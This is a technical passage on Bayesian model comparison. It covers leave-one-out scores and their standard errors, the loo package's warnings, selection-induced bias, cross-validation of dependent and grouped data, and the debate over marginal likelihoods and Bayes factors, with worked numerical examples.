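The lead of the model with individual slopes rose from 1.4 to 5.2 standard errors. The t version of that model led its normal version by 41 nats, with a standard error of 13. Combining these figures shows that heavier tails improved the three models by about 41, 10 and 0 nats, from the largest model to the smallest. The outliers therefore most reduced the score of the model that could otherwise predict people most precisely. An analyst who fitted only the normal models might have concluded that individual slopes were barely worth including.

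In every model, reaction times get longer as the days of short sleep add up, so the comparison did not change the main scientific finding. The estimated variation between people, however, is larger under the t model.

### Warnings in the loo package

Version 2.10.0 of the loo package, released in 2026, builds these findings into its comparison table. The p_worse column uses the normal approximation to give the probability that each model predicts worse than the top-ranked one. Because the models are in order of score, this probability is never below 0.5. A value near 0.5 means new data could easily reverse the ranking.

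Another column shows a warning when that probability is unreliable. The message "N < 100" means there are fewer than 100 observations, in which case Stan's glossary suggests doubling the standard error. The message "|elpd_diff| < 4" means the scores differ by less than 4 nats. If both apply, the table shows only the first, so all three milk comparisons have the sample-size warning although their differences are also below 4. A separate column shows high Pareto k-hat values.

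The second message appears in a comparison of two models for the number of cockroaches caught in 262 apartments. Replacing a square-root term with a flexible curve improved the score by 2.4 nats, with a standard error of 3.2 and a p_worse of 0.78. Vehtari and Bockting were content to use either model.

A user who replied to Aki Vehtari's announcement, *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, had written nearly the same model in two ways, once with an intercept and coefficients that summed to zero, and once without an intercept and with free coefficients. The predictions were essentially identical, yet p_worse was 1.00. The scores differed by 0.1 nats, and the standard error rounded to 0.0. The user was told that a tiny difference can still be many times larger than its standard error, and was referred to the warning printed with the table.

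A probability of 1.00 in such a case does not indicate how large the difference is, and Monte Carlo error alone could produce a gap of 0.1 nats.

To be convincing, a lead needs to be large in nats as well as in standard errors. The manual page for Stan's *loo compare* function says that a difference many times its standard error is "quite certain" even when a warning appears. That is sound for large differences, such as the manual's own example, where one model scores exactly 1 nat higher on each of 32 observations and the 32-nat lead is convincing despite the warning. The advice fails for the user's 0.1 nats and for the values −1, 0, 0 and 1, where B's lead was nearly five standard errors but almost entirely spurious.

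The threshold of 4 is a rule of thumb that Vehtari proposed in the 2020 post as a personal opinion. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, later justified it by noting that a lead of 4 nats with a standard error of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 98% that the leading model is better. The limit for Models A and B offers some further support, since A leads by more than 4 nats in only about 0.16% of large samples when its extra parameter is useless. Neither argument covers a model with many extra parameters or a choice among many models.

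For two models less than 4 nats apart, McLatchie and Vehtari suggest averaging the models' predictions, keeping both models, or using the more complex one after checking that its priors are reasonable.

### Picking the best of many models

Another reader of the 2020 post objected that analysts rarely run cross-validation only once. They look at the score, change the model and run it again until the score stops improving, so the held-out data influence the model. The same thing happens openly when an analyst fits many models and reports the highest score. McLatchie and Vehtari use the term "selection-induced bias" for the amount by which the selected model's leave-one-out score exceeds its true elpd.

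To estimate how large a lead can arise by luck, they suppose that K candidates are all exactly as good as a baseline model, and that their estimated leads are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The largest lead is then about

σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

on average, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 2 nats, the best of 2 models would lead by about 1.3 nats, the best of 10 by 3.3, the best of 100 by 5.2 and the best of 1,000 by 6.6. A lead that would be persuasive between two models chosen in advance is therefore unremarkable for the winner among 100.

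In practice σ is unknown, so McLatchie and Vehtari estimate it from the candidates that score above the median. They use only that half because the estimated leads tend to be skewed and the upper tail determines the maximum. If the largest observed lead is smaller than the formula's result, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent. The loo package runs a similar check whenever it compares more than 11 models, using the median model as the baseline.

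They tested the formula on simulated data sets of 100 observations each. The baseline had only an intercept, and every other candidate added one predictor. When all the predictors were useless, the best candidate's lead over the baseline, averaged over 100 repetitions, closely matched the formula. When one predictor had a real effect, the winner among 100 candidates had a noticeably inflated score unless that predictor explained at least about 9% of the variance.

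The top-ranked model can predict worse than the baseline, because its estimated and true performance move in opposite directions. For 99 unrelated, useless predictors, the largest |Z| has a median of about 2.7. By the limits for nested models, a top-ranked model with that |Z| appears to lead the baseline by 2.6 nats but will predict about 3.6 nats worse on a new data set of the same size. Removing the apparent lead would correct less than half of this error of about 6.2 nats.

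The loss per observation is small, about 0.04 nats in a sample of 100, and McLatchie and Vehtari judged the harm to prediction negligible in their simulation. An inflated score matters more when someone reports it as the selected model's expected performance.

The bias can build up in a forward search, which starts from the baseline and repeatedly adds whichever predictor raises the score most. Once the useful predictors are included, the score can keep rising by chance alone. McLatchie and Vehtari's correction compares each step's gain with the formula's result. If the gain is small enough to be due to chance, they subtract 1.5 times that result. The factor of 1.5 allows for the negative correlation between estimate and truth, but they took the value from a single published example and describe it as heuristic.

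In simulations with 100 predictors, 15 of them useful, the corrected scores stopped rising at about the same point as performance on new data. The correction was too small with only 100 observations and hardly necessary with more than 400. On four real data sets, selecting models by the corrected scores gave slightly smaller models than a well-tested alternative, with similar predictive performance. The correction was too large on one of these data sets, which contained sonar readings.

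The formula assumes that the candidates' leads are independent, but models that share predictors often make similar predictions. Nested cross-validation avoids this assumption. It leaves out each part of the data in turn, repeats the whole selection on the rest, and scores the selected model on the part left out, which multiplies the computing time. Priors that pull weak coefficients towards zero reduce the bias itself by making the candidates' predictions more alike.

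Sivula and colleagues advise against using cross-validation directly to choose among many models. They prefer projection, in which the analyst fits one large model with carefully chosen priors, then looks for a smaller model that reproduces its predictions instead of the noisy outcomes. When there are only a few candidates and none is clearly best, they recommend stacking, which combines the models' predictive distributions using weights chosen for the combination's leave-one-out performance.

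## Dependent data: leaving out one value, a group or the future

If the observations are independent given the parameters, predicting one value from all the others is much like predicting a new value, because the others help only by providing information about the parameters. In a time series, a map or a set of repeated measurements, the others include the value's neighbours, and in a time series also later values that no forecaster would have. A leave-one-out score then measures how well the model fills a gap, which can be much easier than the task the model is meant for.

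### Gap-filling and forecasting in a simple series

In a first-order autoregression, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise:

y_t = φ y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Suppose φ and σ are known, so there are no parameters to learn. A forecaster who has seen the series up to y_{t−1} predicts y_t with mean φ y_{t−1} and variance σ².

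Leave-one-out prediction also uses y_{t+1}. The density of y_t given the rest of the series is proportional to

exp(−[(y_t − φ y_{t−1})² + (y_{t+1} − φ y_t)²] / (2σ²)).

The coefficient of y_t² in the square brackets is 1 + φ², so this distribution is normal with mean φ(y_{t−1} + y_{t+1})/(1 + φ²) and variance σ²/(1 + φ²).

If φ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the predictive variance is 0.55 for filling the gap and 1 for forecasting. The expected log score for filling the gap is higher by ½ ln(1 + φ²) = 0.30 nats per value, or about 30 nats over 100 values, although the model is correct in both cases.

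Some models gain more than others, and this affects comparisons between them. Suppose the other model is a random walk (φ = 1) with the same σ. To fill a gap, the random walk gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5, and the true model gives each 0.497. Their forecasts of the distant future differ much more, because the true model's forecasts return towards 0 and the random walk's do not.

| Task | True model's expected lead per value (nats) |
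|---|---|
| Filling a gap of one value | 0.0027 |
| Forecasting one step ahead | 0.026 |
| Forecasting ten steps ahead | 0.23 |

The true model scores better in every row, but its advantage when filling gaps is less than an eightieth of its advantage when forecasting ten steps ahead. An analyst who needs long forecasts could easily conclude from leave-one-out scores that the models are equally good.

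### Leaving out the future

Leave-future-out validation imitates forecasting. It fits the model to the start of the series, scores the next value, adds that value to the data and continues to the end. The analyst chooses a minimum history of L values, so a series of N values needs N − L fits. (With no minimum history, the total would be the log marginal likelihood.)

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, avoid most of these fits by importance sampling:

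1. Fit the model to the first L values and score the next one.
2. Move forward by one value. Weight each draw θ_s from the last fit by the product of p(y_j | earlier values, θ_s) over all the values y_j added since that fit.
3. Smooth the weights with PSIS. If k-hat is at most 0.7, use the weighted draws to estimate the density of the next value.
4. If k-hat is higher, refit the model to all the values so far and use the new draws.
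5. Repeat to the end of the series and add up the logarithms.

These weights are products of densities, while leave-one-out weights are reciprocals of densities. Adding data usually narrows the posterior, so draws from the earlier posterior tend to cover the updated one. Bürkner and colleagues also tried working backwards from the full-data posterior, which took more refits and was no more accurate.

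In their simulations of series with 200 values, the algorithm refitted the model at no more than 3% of the values on average. They also applied it to the water level of Lake Huron in each year from 1875 to 1972, using a model in which each level depends on the previous four. For the 78 levels after the first 20 years, the exact score was −93.48, and the approximation gave −93.62 with three refits. For 727 predictions of the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, the exact score was −2345.7, and the approximation gave −2344.9 with six refits.

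The leave-one-out score for the same 78 lake levels was −88.9, which is 4.6 nats higher than the exact forecasting score. This understates the difference between the two tasks, because the code in Stan's tutorial on this example computes the leave-one-out score from the density of each level given only the earlier levels and the parameters. Later levels improve the parameter estimates, but the code never uses the next year's level directly to predict the missing one. In the autoregression with φ = 0.9, doing so would raise the score by about 23 nats over 78 values.

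The method can also score several future values at once, but the approximation is then less accurate. For forecasts of four years at a time, Stan's tutorial gives an exact score of −405.5 and an approximate score of −409.1.

### Leaving out a whole group

In grouped data, the analyst has to decide whether the model will predict new members of groups already in the data or members of new groups. Liu and Rue give the example of pupils in classes, classes in schools and schools in regions. Leaving out one pupil's grade imitates predicting the grade of another pupil in a class already in the data. The analyst has to leave out a whole class to imitate predicting a grade in a new class, and a whole school to imitate predicting one in a new school.

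The held-out values can then be scored in two ways. The pointwise score adds up a separate log density for each value in group g,

Σ ln p(y_i | y_-g),

where y_-g stands for the data from all the other groups. The joint score is the log density of the whole group at once:

ln p(y_g | y_-g).

By the chain rule of probability, the joint score equals the sum of the log scores for predicting each value from the other groups and the earlier values in its own group. It therefore also tests whether the model correctly predicts how the values vary together. For example, suppose a forecast for two values has means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The pointwise score is −2.84 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The joint score is −1.53 for (1, 1) and −11.01 for (1, −1), because the forecast implies that the two values are likely to be similar.

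These choices can affect whether one model appears better than another. Suppose there are 30 groups of five values, and each value is the sum of a group effect and noise. The group effects and noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One model uses this structure. The other treats all the values as independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct distribution for any single value on its own.

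When one value is missing, the grouped model learns about the group effect from the other four, which reduces its predictive variance from 2 to 1.2. Its expected lead is ½ ln(2/1.2) = 0.255 nats per value, or 38 nats in total. When a whole group is missing, both models predict each of its values with mean 0 and variance 2, so their pointwise scores are identical. The joint score favours the grouped model again, because it correctly gives any two values in a group a correlation of 0.5. Its expected lead is

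−½ ln[(1 − 0.5)⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.5)] = 0.84 nats per group,

or 25 nats in total.

### Growth curves of 30 rats

Real data show the same pattern. Vehtari (2019), in *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, compares three models of the weights of 30 young rats, each weighed once a week for five weeks. One model fits the same straight line to every rat, another gives each rat its own starting level, and the largest also gives each rat its own slope. The largest model had the best score every time. The table shows how far the other two fell below it, in nats, with standard errors in brackets.

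| Left out | Scoring | Own level | Same line for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | One value | 22.8 (10.1) | 108.8 (13.8) |
| One rat | Pointwise | 7.2 (4.0) | 7.5 (4.9) |
| One rat | Joint | 19.4 (7.7) | 80.9 (18.8) |

The first row is for predicting a missing weight for a rat with four other recorded weights, where knowing that rat's own line helps a great deal. The second row is for predicting a new rat's weight on a single day. With no data on the new rat, fitting a separate line for each rat is little better than fitting a common line with a wide spread around it. The third row is for predicting a new rat's whole growth curve, and the differences are large again because a rat that is heavy one week is usually heavy the next.

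Compared with a common line, including individual levels improves the joint score by 61.5 nats and the pointwise score in the second row by only 0.3 nats. The pointwise result is correct for someone who will weigh each new rat once, but it is a poor guide to whether rats differ. An analyst who saw only that row might conclude that individual levels are not worth including.

Leaving out more data changes the prediction task only if whole groups are removed. When Vehtari divided the 150 weights at random into ten folds, the two smaller models were 22.2 and 104.4 nats behind, close to the leave-one-out results. Most left-out weights still had others from the same rat in the data used for fitting.

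Another comparison simulates predicting a rat's growth after weighing it once. It uses the first weight as a predictor and scores the other four jointly. The model with individual levels scored 22.1 nats worse than the largest model (standard error 13.1), and the model with a common slope and no individual levels scored 49.9 nats worse (standard error 12.3).

### Choosing regressors in a time series

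The choice between pointwise and joint scoring also matters when the analyst only wants to know which regressors (explanatory variables) to include. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, using simulated series in which each value depends on the two previous values, a constant and two regressors with coefficients of ½ and 1. Both candidate models used only one previous value and omitted the regressor with a coefficient of 1. Only the larger model included the regressor with a coefficient of ½, so it was closer to the truth.

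When successive values were independent, pointwise and joint scores selected the larger model about equally often. With strong dependence (coefficients of 0.75 and 0.2 on the two previous values) and series of 100 values, pointwise scores selected the smaller model almost every time, while the error rate of joint scores hardly changed. When the coefficient of the included regressor was 2 instead of ½, both kinds of score selected the correct model except under the strongest dependence.

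Part of the reason is that one large shock moves many successive values in the same direction. Pointwise scoring counts the shock's effect at each of those values, while joint scoring accounts for the earlier values and so counts it mainly once. The pointwise scores therefore varied much more from one series to another than the joint scores did.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated the expected scores from the true distribution. Under strong dependence, the pointwise version usually favoured the smaller model too, so errors in the estimates were not the only problem. Choosing that model was a mistake by their standard, which was how well a model jointly predicted a new series. Someone who needed only isolated values from a new series might have done better with the smaller model.

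Leave-future-out validation chose the wrong model substantially more often than methods that also train on later values, because it trains on shorter series. Cooper and colleagues argue that leaving out every later value is unlikely to be the best design for choosing a model. Bürkner and colleagues recommend it for a different purpose, estimating how well a model will forecast. Scores that are too high for both models can still rank them correctly, but using later values can also hide most of the difference between the models, as in the random-walk example.

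For choosing regressors, Cooper and colleagues recommend checking each model, then using pointwise scores if dependence is weak and the result is clear. Otherwise they recommend leaving out blocks of values and scoring each block jointly, even if the model will only forecast one step ahead.

Similar results hold for spatial data. Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025), in *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, simulated data on a grid of 576 squares and left out blocks of 1 to 64 squares. When spatial dependence, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.5 or less, block size and the choice between joint and pointwise scoring made little difference to which regressors were selected. At 0.75 or more, larger blocks made joint scoring moderately more accurate and pointwise scoring less accurate.

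They also compared 15 models of childhood vaccination in 1,156 Australian areas, where the estimated dependence was 0.86. Joint and pointwise scores selected the same model. For all but a handful of the 105 pairs of models, the difference in joint score was larger relative to its standard error than the difference in pointwise score. But those standard errors came from only 12 folds, so they are uncertain.

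### Automatic groups

Some models combine effects of time, place and group membership, and it may not be obvious what to leave out. Liu and Rue propose choosing the groups from the fitted model. Their method applies to the latent Gaussian models that INLA fits. If two normal quantities have correlation ρ, learning one reduces the variance of the other by a fraction ρ², so the method removes the observations whose linear predictors are most strongly correlated with that of the target:

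1. Fit the model to all the data and compute the correlations between the linear predictors, normally from the posterior.
2. For observation i, sort all the observations by the absolute size of their correlation with it. Observation i comes first, with a correlation of 1.
3. Put observations with equal correlations into the same set, and take the first m sets as the group. Liu and Rue suggest a small number such as m = 3.
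4. Leave out the whole group, but score only observation i.
5. Repeat for every observation and average the log scores.

The R-INLA software adjusts the original fit for each missing group, so it does not need to refit the model.

For the autoregression, m = 1 gives ordinary leave-one-out validation. Each increase of one in m removes one more value on either side, so the nearest remaining values are m steps away. With φ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the predictive variance is 0.55 for m = 1, 1.09 for m = 2 and 1.61 for m = 3. The variance is 1 for forecasting one step ahead and 1.81 for two steps, so predicting a left-out value with the suggested m = 3 is harder than forecasting one step ahead but easier than forecasting two.

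Liu and Rue found much the same in a simulated series of 2,000 values with φ = 0.9. They extended a curve fitted to the forecasting scores and estimated that leave-one-out validation was as easy as forecasting 0.4 steps ahead, while m = 2 was about as easy as forecasting one step ahead. They caution that this conversion applies only to that model.

In a model of pupils with only a class effect, all pupils in the same class have the same linear predictor, so the correlation between their predictors is 1. Even m = 1 therefore removes the whole class, which is like predicting a pupil from a new class.

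In a larger test, Liu and Rue compared 12 models of monthly dengue cases in 558 regions of Brazil from 2001 to 2019 (127,224 observations). They built the groups from the simplest model and used the same groups for all 12, so that every model was tested on the same task. Most groups consisted of nearby months in the same region and year.

The two kinds of validation favoured different models. Leave-one-out scores put models with water-supply shortages ahead of models with urbanisation by 0.0002 nats per observation, or about 25 nats in total. With the automatic groups, the urbanisation models led by at least 0.0005 nats per observation, or about 64 nats in total. Liu and Rue explain that the model relies less on patterns in time and space, and more on the explanatory variables, when the closest observations are removed. They report no standard errors for these gaps, so the reversal could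 partly reflect sampling uncertainty.

Automatic groups are a default for when the prediction task is unclear. When an analyst knows the task, Liu and Rue recommend designing the groups to match it.

### Fewer parts and longer computation

Leaving out more values at a time gives fewer separate results to compare. The 150 rat weights give 150 leave-one-out differences between two models but only 30 joint differences, well below the 100 that Sivula and colleagues suggest for a reliable standard error. When each forecast covers M values, successive forecasts overlap, so Bürkner and colleagues suggest calculating the standard error from every M-th result. Forecasting the lake levels four years at a time would leave about 19 results.

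Each fit also has less data. In their study of autoregressions, Cooper and colleagues found that larger blocks at first led to fewer wrong choices under dependence, but eventually to more as the remaining data shrank.

Computation is harder too, because importance sampling often fails when a whole group is removed. Han and Gelman (2025), in *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models*, studied a model of 919 household radon measurements from 85 Minnesota counties. A single fit took about 15 minutes, so refitting without each county in turn could take up to 21 hours. PSIS was accurate for counties with few measurements but less accurate for counties with more, the largest of which had 116.

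Their alternative removes a county gradually by raising the likelihood of that county's data to a power that falls in stages from 1 to 0. At each stage it reweights and resamples the draws, then moves each one with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The software chooses the stages so that the weights never become too uneven, and it skips the intermediate stages for counties with little influence. The results were close to those from refitting, and the method was faster for every county.

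Another option is to run all the refits in parallel. Cooper and colleagues did this on graphics processors and found that, for moderately large problems, the full set of refits took about as long as one ordinary fit. This saves time but does not increase the number of groups.

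## Leave-one-out scores and the marginal likelihood

The log marginal likelihood is also a sum of log scores. By the chain rule of probability,

ln p(y) = ln p(y_1) + ln p(y_2 | y_1) + … + ln p(y_n | y_1, …, y_{n−1}).

In the log marginal likelihood, the prediction of y_1 uses only the prior, that of y_2 uses the prior and one observation, and only that of y_n uses n − 1 observations, whereas every prediction in a leave-one-out score uses n − 1. Reordering the observations changes the individual terms of the log marginal likelihood but not their sum.

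The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the models' prior odds by the Bayes factor gives their posterior odds, so many Bayesians use it to judge which model the data support.

### The influence of the prior

Model B's predictions don't depend on the data, so its summed log CPOs and its log marginal likelihood are both −18.09 for the values −1, 0, 0, 1 and 5. Model A has no usable marginal likelihood because its prior is flat. Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026) explain in *Stochastic Bayes factors* that such a prior contains an arbitrary constant, and that the Bayes factor is proportional to it. The constant cancels in the CPOs, as shown earlier.

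Suppose Model A instead has a normal prior for μ with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its log marginal likelihood is then

−(5/2) ln(2π) − ½ ln(1 + 5s²) − ½ [27 − 25s²/(1 + 5s²)].

| Prior standard deviation s | Log marginal likelihood | Lead over Model B | Leave-one-out score | Lead over Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.91 | 1.19 | −18.33 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −18.71 | −0.61 | −18.89 | −0.80 |
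| 100 | −21.00 | −2.91 | −18.90 | −0.81 |
| 1,000 | −23.31 | −5.21 | −18.90 | −0.81 |

Once the prior is wide, making it ten times wider lowers Model A's log marginal likelihood by about ln 10 = 2.30 nats but barely changes its leave-one-out score. The posterior hardly changes either, with a mean of 0.998 when s is 10 and 1.000 when s is 100.

Nearly all the loss comes from the first prediction. When s goes from 10 to 100, the log score for the first observation, −1, which is predicted from the prior alone, falls from −3.23 to −5.52. The other four log scores together change by 0.004 nats. More data would not remove the loss, because the first term stays in the sum. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) likewise notes that the prior's influence on parameter estimates typically fades as data accumulate, but its influence on the marginal likelihood remains.

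Defenders of Bayes factors reply that the prior is part of the model. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) argues that different priors express different hypotheses, and that analysts should recompute the Bayes factor over a range of them. This is a good answer when the prior expresses a theory about the parameter, but a weaker one when the analyst chose a wide prior only to keep it from affecting the estimates. The choice between a width of 100 and 1,000 then has no scientific meaning, yet it changes the Bayes factor tenfold.

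### Dropping the first terms

A common remedy is to use the first few observations only for training and add up the remaining terms. Gustafsson and Villani trace this idea to work from the 1990s on partial, intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors, much of which dealt with improper priors such as the flat prior in Model A.

In the example, dropping the term for the −1 gives Model A a log score of −15.48 for the other four values, whether s is 10, 100 or 1,000. But the comparison between the models now depends on which observation comes first. Model A leads by 1.20 nats when the −1 is the training value, but Model B leads by 10.80 nats when the 5 is, because Model A then predicts the other four values badly. If the data have no natural order, the comparison should therefore average over many training sets.

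Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, showed that the marginal likelihood already contains such averages. Let S_p be the average log score per held-out observation over every possible way of leaving out p observations and predicting each from the other n − p. Then

ln p(y) = S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n.

The log marginal likelihood is the same for every order of the observations, so the proof can average it over all n! orders without changing it. In that average, the i-th term of the sum becomes the mean log score over all training sets of i − 1 observations and all choices of the next one, which is S_{n−i+1}. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of S_1 to S_n, with each size of training set counted once. The leave-one-out score is n × S_1, so it includes only predictions made from n − 1 observations, the largest training sets.

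This makes the marginal likelihood an unusual form of cross-validation. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to use validation sets as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They suggest summing only S_1 to S_P, which reserves at least n − P observations for training.

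They tested this on 100 simulated points scattered around a straight line, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. The table shows how much better the line scored than the constant. The cumulative score uses at least 10% of the data for training and is rescaled to 100 observations.

| Prior variance of the coefficients | Lead by log marginal likelihood | Lead by cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
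| 0.1 | 3.25 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | −1.99 | 2.89 |

With the widest prior, the marginal likelihood ranks the wrong model first. The cumulative score is much more stable, but its ability to reject an unnecessary parameter still depends on the amount of training data. With a prior variance of 1, the line scored 1.13 nats higher than the quadratic when training sets could be as small as 10% of the data, but only 0.16 nats higher when they contained at least 90%.

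A second example used medical records of 332 people to test whether a measure of family history helps predict diabetes. Making the prior variance ten times larger reduced the predictor's lead from 1.07 nats to −0.05 by marginal likelihood, but only from 1.50 to 1.36 by the cumulative score. The posterior for the predictor's coefficient looked the same under both priors. Fong and Holmes call the original 1.07 nats strong evidence, but it corresponds to a Bayes factor of 2.9, which is "anecdotal", the weakest category on the scale that Egidi and Ntzoufras describe.

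### Gronau and Wagenmakers's objection

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, argued that leave-one-out scores give too little support to a simple law that fits the data perfectly. Suppose that n trials all succeed, and we compare the law that every trial succeeds with a model whose unknown success rate θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

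The law gives every success a probability of 1, so all its log scores are 0. For the unknown rate, the posterior after n − 1 successes is proportional to θ^(n−1), and the probability of another success is

∫ θⁿ dθ / ∫ θ^(n−1) dθ = n/(n + 1).

All n CPOs have this value, so the law's leave-one-out lead is n ln((n + 1)/n). The lead is always below 1 nat because ln(1 + x) is less than x for every positive x.

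The unknown-rate model's marginal likelihood is ∫ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1), which is also the product of the successive predictions 1/2, 2/3, …, n/(n + 1). The law's marginal likelihood is 1, so the log Bayes factor in its favour is ln(n + 1), which grows without limit as n increases.

| Successes in a row | Leave-one-out lead of the law | Log Bayes factor for the law | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2 |
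| 10 | 0.953 | 2.398 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 6.909 | 1,001 |

Gronau and Wagenmakers propose that confirming cases should always support the law, that more of them should support it more, and that the support should grow without limit. The leave-one-out lead fails the third requirement. Under another common prior, Beta(½, ½), it also fails the second, because the lead falls from 0.69 nats after one success towards 0.50 as successes accumulate. Gronau and Wagenmakers also found that the lead cannot exceed 1 nat for a fair coin that lands heads exactly half the time, or for normal data with a sample mean of exactly 0. The normal case matches the earlier limit for Models A and B when Z is 0.

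Conditioning on the other n − 1 successes doesn't change the law's predictions, but it moves the unknown-rate model's estimate of the rate close to 1. The leave-one-out comparison therefore doesn't count how bad that model's predictions were at the start.

The choice of prior can also matter for leave-one-out scores, contrary to the belief that it hardly affects them. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the law's leave-one-out lead approaches b nats as successes accumulate. The Bayes factor depends on the prior even more. After 1,000 successes, changing the prior from Beta(½, ½) to Beta(1, 5) raises the leave-one-out lead from 0.50 to 4.99 nats and the log Bayes factor from 4.03 to 29.77.

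### The reply from Vehtari and colleagues

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, consider the property already known, and unimportant because the two models' predictions converge. They see little difference between concluding that the law is best and concluding that the model with an unknown rate is best and that its rate is very close to 1.

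An exact calculation supports the leave-one-out scores as measures of predictive advantage. If the law is true, the unknown-rate model gives each new trial a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the law's actual lead over n new trials is n ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)). This is 0.870 nats for n = 10 and 0.9985 for n = 1,000, close to the leave-one-out estimates of 0.953 and 0.9995. A lead that kept growing with n would overstate the law's predictive advantage.

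Vehtari and colleagues concede that cross-validation has a more serious weakness. It assumes that future data will resemble the observed data, but the true success rate might be slightly below 1 even if every observed trial succeeded. A rate of 99.9% produces 1,000 successes in a row 37% of the time. After such a run, the law that every trial succeeds has the better leave-one-out score, and the standard error of the difference is zero because all the paired differences are equal. But the law's expected score on new data is minus infinity, because it gives failure a probability of zero.

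The Bayes factor does not prevent this mistake. Its value of 1,001, or 6.9 nats, comes from comparing the law with a uniform prior, which treats a 5% success rate as just as plausible as a 95% one. If the alternative instead has a Beta(1000, 1) prior, whose mean is about 0.999, the Bayes factor for the law after 1,000 successes is only 2, or 0.69 nats, and the leave-one-out lead is 0.50 nats. Most of the original 6.9 nats came from the uniform prior's poor early predictions.

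Vehtari and colleagues object more broadly to Gronau and Wagenmakers' assumption that one of the models is true, which is rare in practice. They write that when every candidate is wrong, the marginal likelihood "will always confidently select the wrong model", while leave-one-out methods can indicate that no single model is right.

Analysts can draw different conclusions from a leave-one-out difference and a log Bayes factor even when the two are equal. Suppose an event occurs in exactly 500 of 1,000 trials, and we compare constant forecasts of 42% and 60%. Neither forecast has parameters, so both measures favour 42% by 7.4 nats. With equal prior odds, the posterior probability of the 42% model is 0.9994. Analysts using leave-one-out scores would calculate a standard error of 11.5 nats for the same difference, which makes the ranking look uncertain. The posterior probability is correct if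 one of the two forecasts must be true, but 500 events is more than five standard deviations from the number expected under either forecast.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking for weighting models. Stacking would give the two forecasts weights of 0.56 and 0.44, for a combined forecast of 50%, which is better than either alone.

### The rejoinder

Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that psychologists build models to understand the mind, and that prediction is only a means to that end. In *Rejoinder* (2019), they deny that Bayes factors require a true model. In their view, prior probabilities for models express relative plausibility within a chosen set, just as a prior for a parameter does within a model, so anyone who rejects one kind of prior should reject the other. They add that if every model fits badly, researchers should develop better ones.

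This supports the calculation but limits what the result means. In the example with forecasts of 42% and 60%, a probability of 0.9994 favors 42% over 60% but does not make 42% believable.

They are more persuasive about stacking. In the example of repeated successes, stacking gives the law a weight of 1 for any number of trials. They ask whether two white swans would be enough to establish that all swans are white. Their second example has 10 successes in 20 trials and compares three models, which place the success rate below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 0.75. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, but stacking gives it a weight of 0 and the other two models 0.5 each.

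This happens because, with one success left out, 9 successes remain in 19 trials, so the middle model gives the missing success a probability of only 0.479, while the average of the two extreme models gives it 0.498. Averaging the extreme models gains only 0.8 nats in total over 20 trials, and the final prediction is 50% either way. The example is a reason not to read stacking weights as evidence for separate models, but it is no objection to the leave-one-out scores themselves, which put the middle model 2.9 nats ahead of each extreme one.

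They also argue that all data arrive in some order, so leave-one-out validation always uses the future to predict the past. That matters for time series, but not when the order carries no information.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

An analyst who will fit a model to all the data and then predict similar cases should use the leave-one-out score. Poor predictions made from only the first few observations are irrelevant, because nobody will make such predictions again. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a study of models for reconstructing evolutionary trees, argues that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best approximation and recommends leave-one-out cross-validation.

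The Bayes factor is suited to choosing between theories that make different claims about the world, even if their predictions eventually agree. Vehtari agrees that cross-validation does not directly answer whether an effect is non-zero. *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* shows the difference with simulated rolls of a 100-sided die. When the die was fair, the evidence for the fair model kept growing when measured by marginal likelihood but stayed roughly flat when measured by cross-validation, because the more flexible model's estimated frequencies approached the same values. The models still differ about the die itself, since only the fair model implies that the die is symmetrical, which someone could check with calipers.

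To use a Bayes factor, an analyst needs priors they are willing to defend as part of each theory, and needs to check how much the result changes under other reasonable priors. Converting the Bayes factor into a probability that a theory is true also requires prior odds. If the law had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a Bayes factor of 1,001 would raise that probability to only about 50%. The leave-one-out score is safer when the priors are improper, or when they are wide and were chosen for convenience.

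Fong and Holmes's cumulative score is a compromise whose behaviour depends on the size of the training set. If m of the n successes are reserved for training, the law's lead is ln((n + 1)/(m + 1)). Reserving 10% of the data keeps the lead below ln 10 = 2.30 nats however large n gets, so with that split the score also fails Gronau and Wagenmakers's last requirement. One of Fong and Holmes's suggested defaults instead caps the training set at ten observations per parameter. The lead is then 4.51 nats after 1,000 successes and keeps growing, while the score excludes the predictions that relied almost entirely on the prior.
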